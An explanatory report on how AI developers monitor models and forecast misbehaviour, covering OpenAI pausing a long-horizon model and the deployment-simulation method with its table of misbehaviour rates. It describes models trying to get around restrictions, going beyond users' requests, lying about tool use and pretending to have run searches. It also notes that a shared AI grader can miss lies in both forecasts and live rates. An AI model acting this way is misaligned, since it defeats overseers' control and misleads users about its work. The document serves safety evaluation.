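A developer that monitors a system closely can find problems before anyone complains. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Monitoring revealed unwanted actions that the existing tests had missed, including attempts to get around restrictions, and OpenAI paused access to the model.

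Tests on short tasks can be poor predictors of behavior on long ones. Suppose each step of a task has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an unwanted action. A 10-step task then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of at least one such action, but a 10,000-step task has a chance of almost 10%. The real risk may rise faster, because this model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models gave up. A series of steps can also be unacceptable even if each step looks harmless.

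OpenAI built new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole series of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

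That is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no failure rates, and a few weeks of limited use can't rule out a rare failure. OpenAI similarly cautions in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in every setting.

### Forecasts from past conversations

Tests built from incidents can show whether a model repeats a known failure, but not how often it will fail in ordinary use. For that purpose, Williams and colleagues tested a method called deployment simulation on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It has four steps:

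1. Take a random sample of conversations with the current model, from users who allow this, and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have another AI model check each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast.
4. After the release, check real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

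The table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The "difficult prompts" column gives test scores converted into live rates using the relation between the two for earlier models.

| Misbehaviour | Deployment simulation | Same rate as previous model | Difficult prompts | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | – | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
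| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | – | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | – | 35.2 |

(In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search.)

Across three releases, the simulation's forecasts were wrong by a factor of 1.75 on average. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, for calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of 21. Where both methods were available and the live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts.

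The simulation did not clearly beat the assumption that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it was closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better on the study's main statistical measure. It did better in the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer in 8 of them. But nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much, so a developer can't use this result to choose between the two forecasts.

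Combining the simulation with the no-change forecast would have helped only a little. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the typical error was a factor of 1.75 for the simulation, 1.80 for the no-change forecast and 1.74 for their geometric mean. In 16 of the 20 categories, both forecasts were too high or both were too low, so averaging could not cancel their errors. Averaging would, however, have cut the largest error from a factor of 21 to about 8.

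Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the live service, such as how the model's tools worked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues have since fixed one likely cause, but tools are still hard to simulate, because a model that edits files or searches the web needs realistic responses. They had another model imitate the tools in records of programming work by OpenAI staff. A third model, asked to pick the real session from pairs of one real and one simulated, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

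Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, but improved the method and revised the forecasts afterwards, before looking at the live results. They later corrected errors that had made their method look better than it was. The same AI grader produced both the forecasts and the "actual" rates. If it fails to detect some kind of lie, both figures will be too low and the forecast may still look accurate.

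OpenAI has begun to use such forecasts. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it reported that the model went beyond users' requests more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. Many of the observations came from deployment simulation, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Publishing a forecast before release lets outsiders compare it with later reports.

Outsiders can't repeat the full method, because only the developer has recent private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) argue in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that governments and independent researchers also need realistic ways to evaluate these systems. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose to a factor of 2.44. In 63.9% of comparisons, the forecasts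 correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less, which is better than guessing but probably not accurate enough to settle a dispute over a particular release.

Simulation can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of 1 million. OpenAI still considers traditional tests better for rare but severe failures, even though a high failure rate on difficult prompts is a poor guide to how often users will see the failure.
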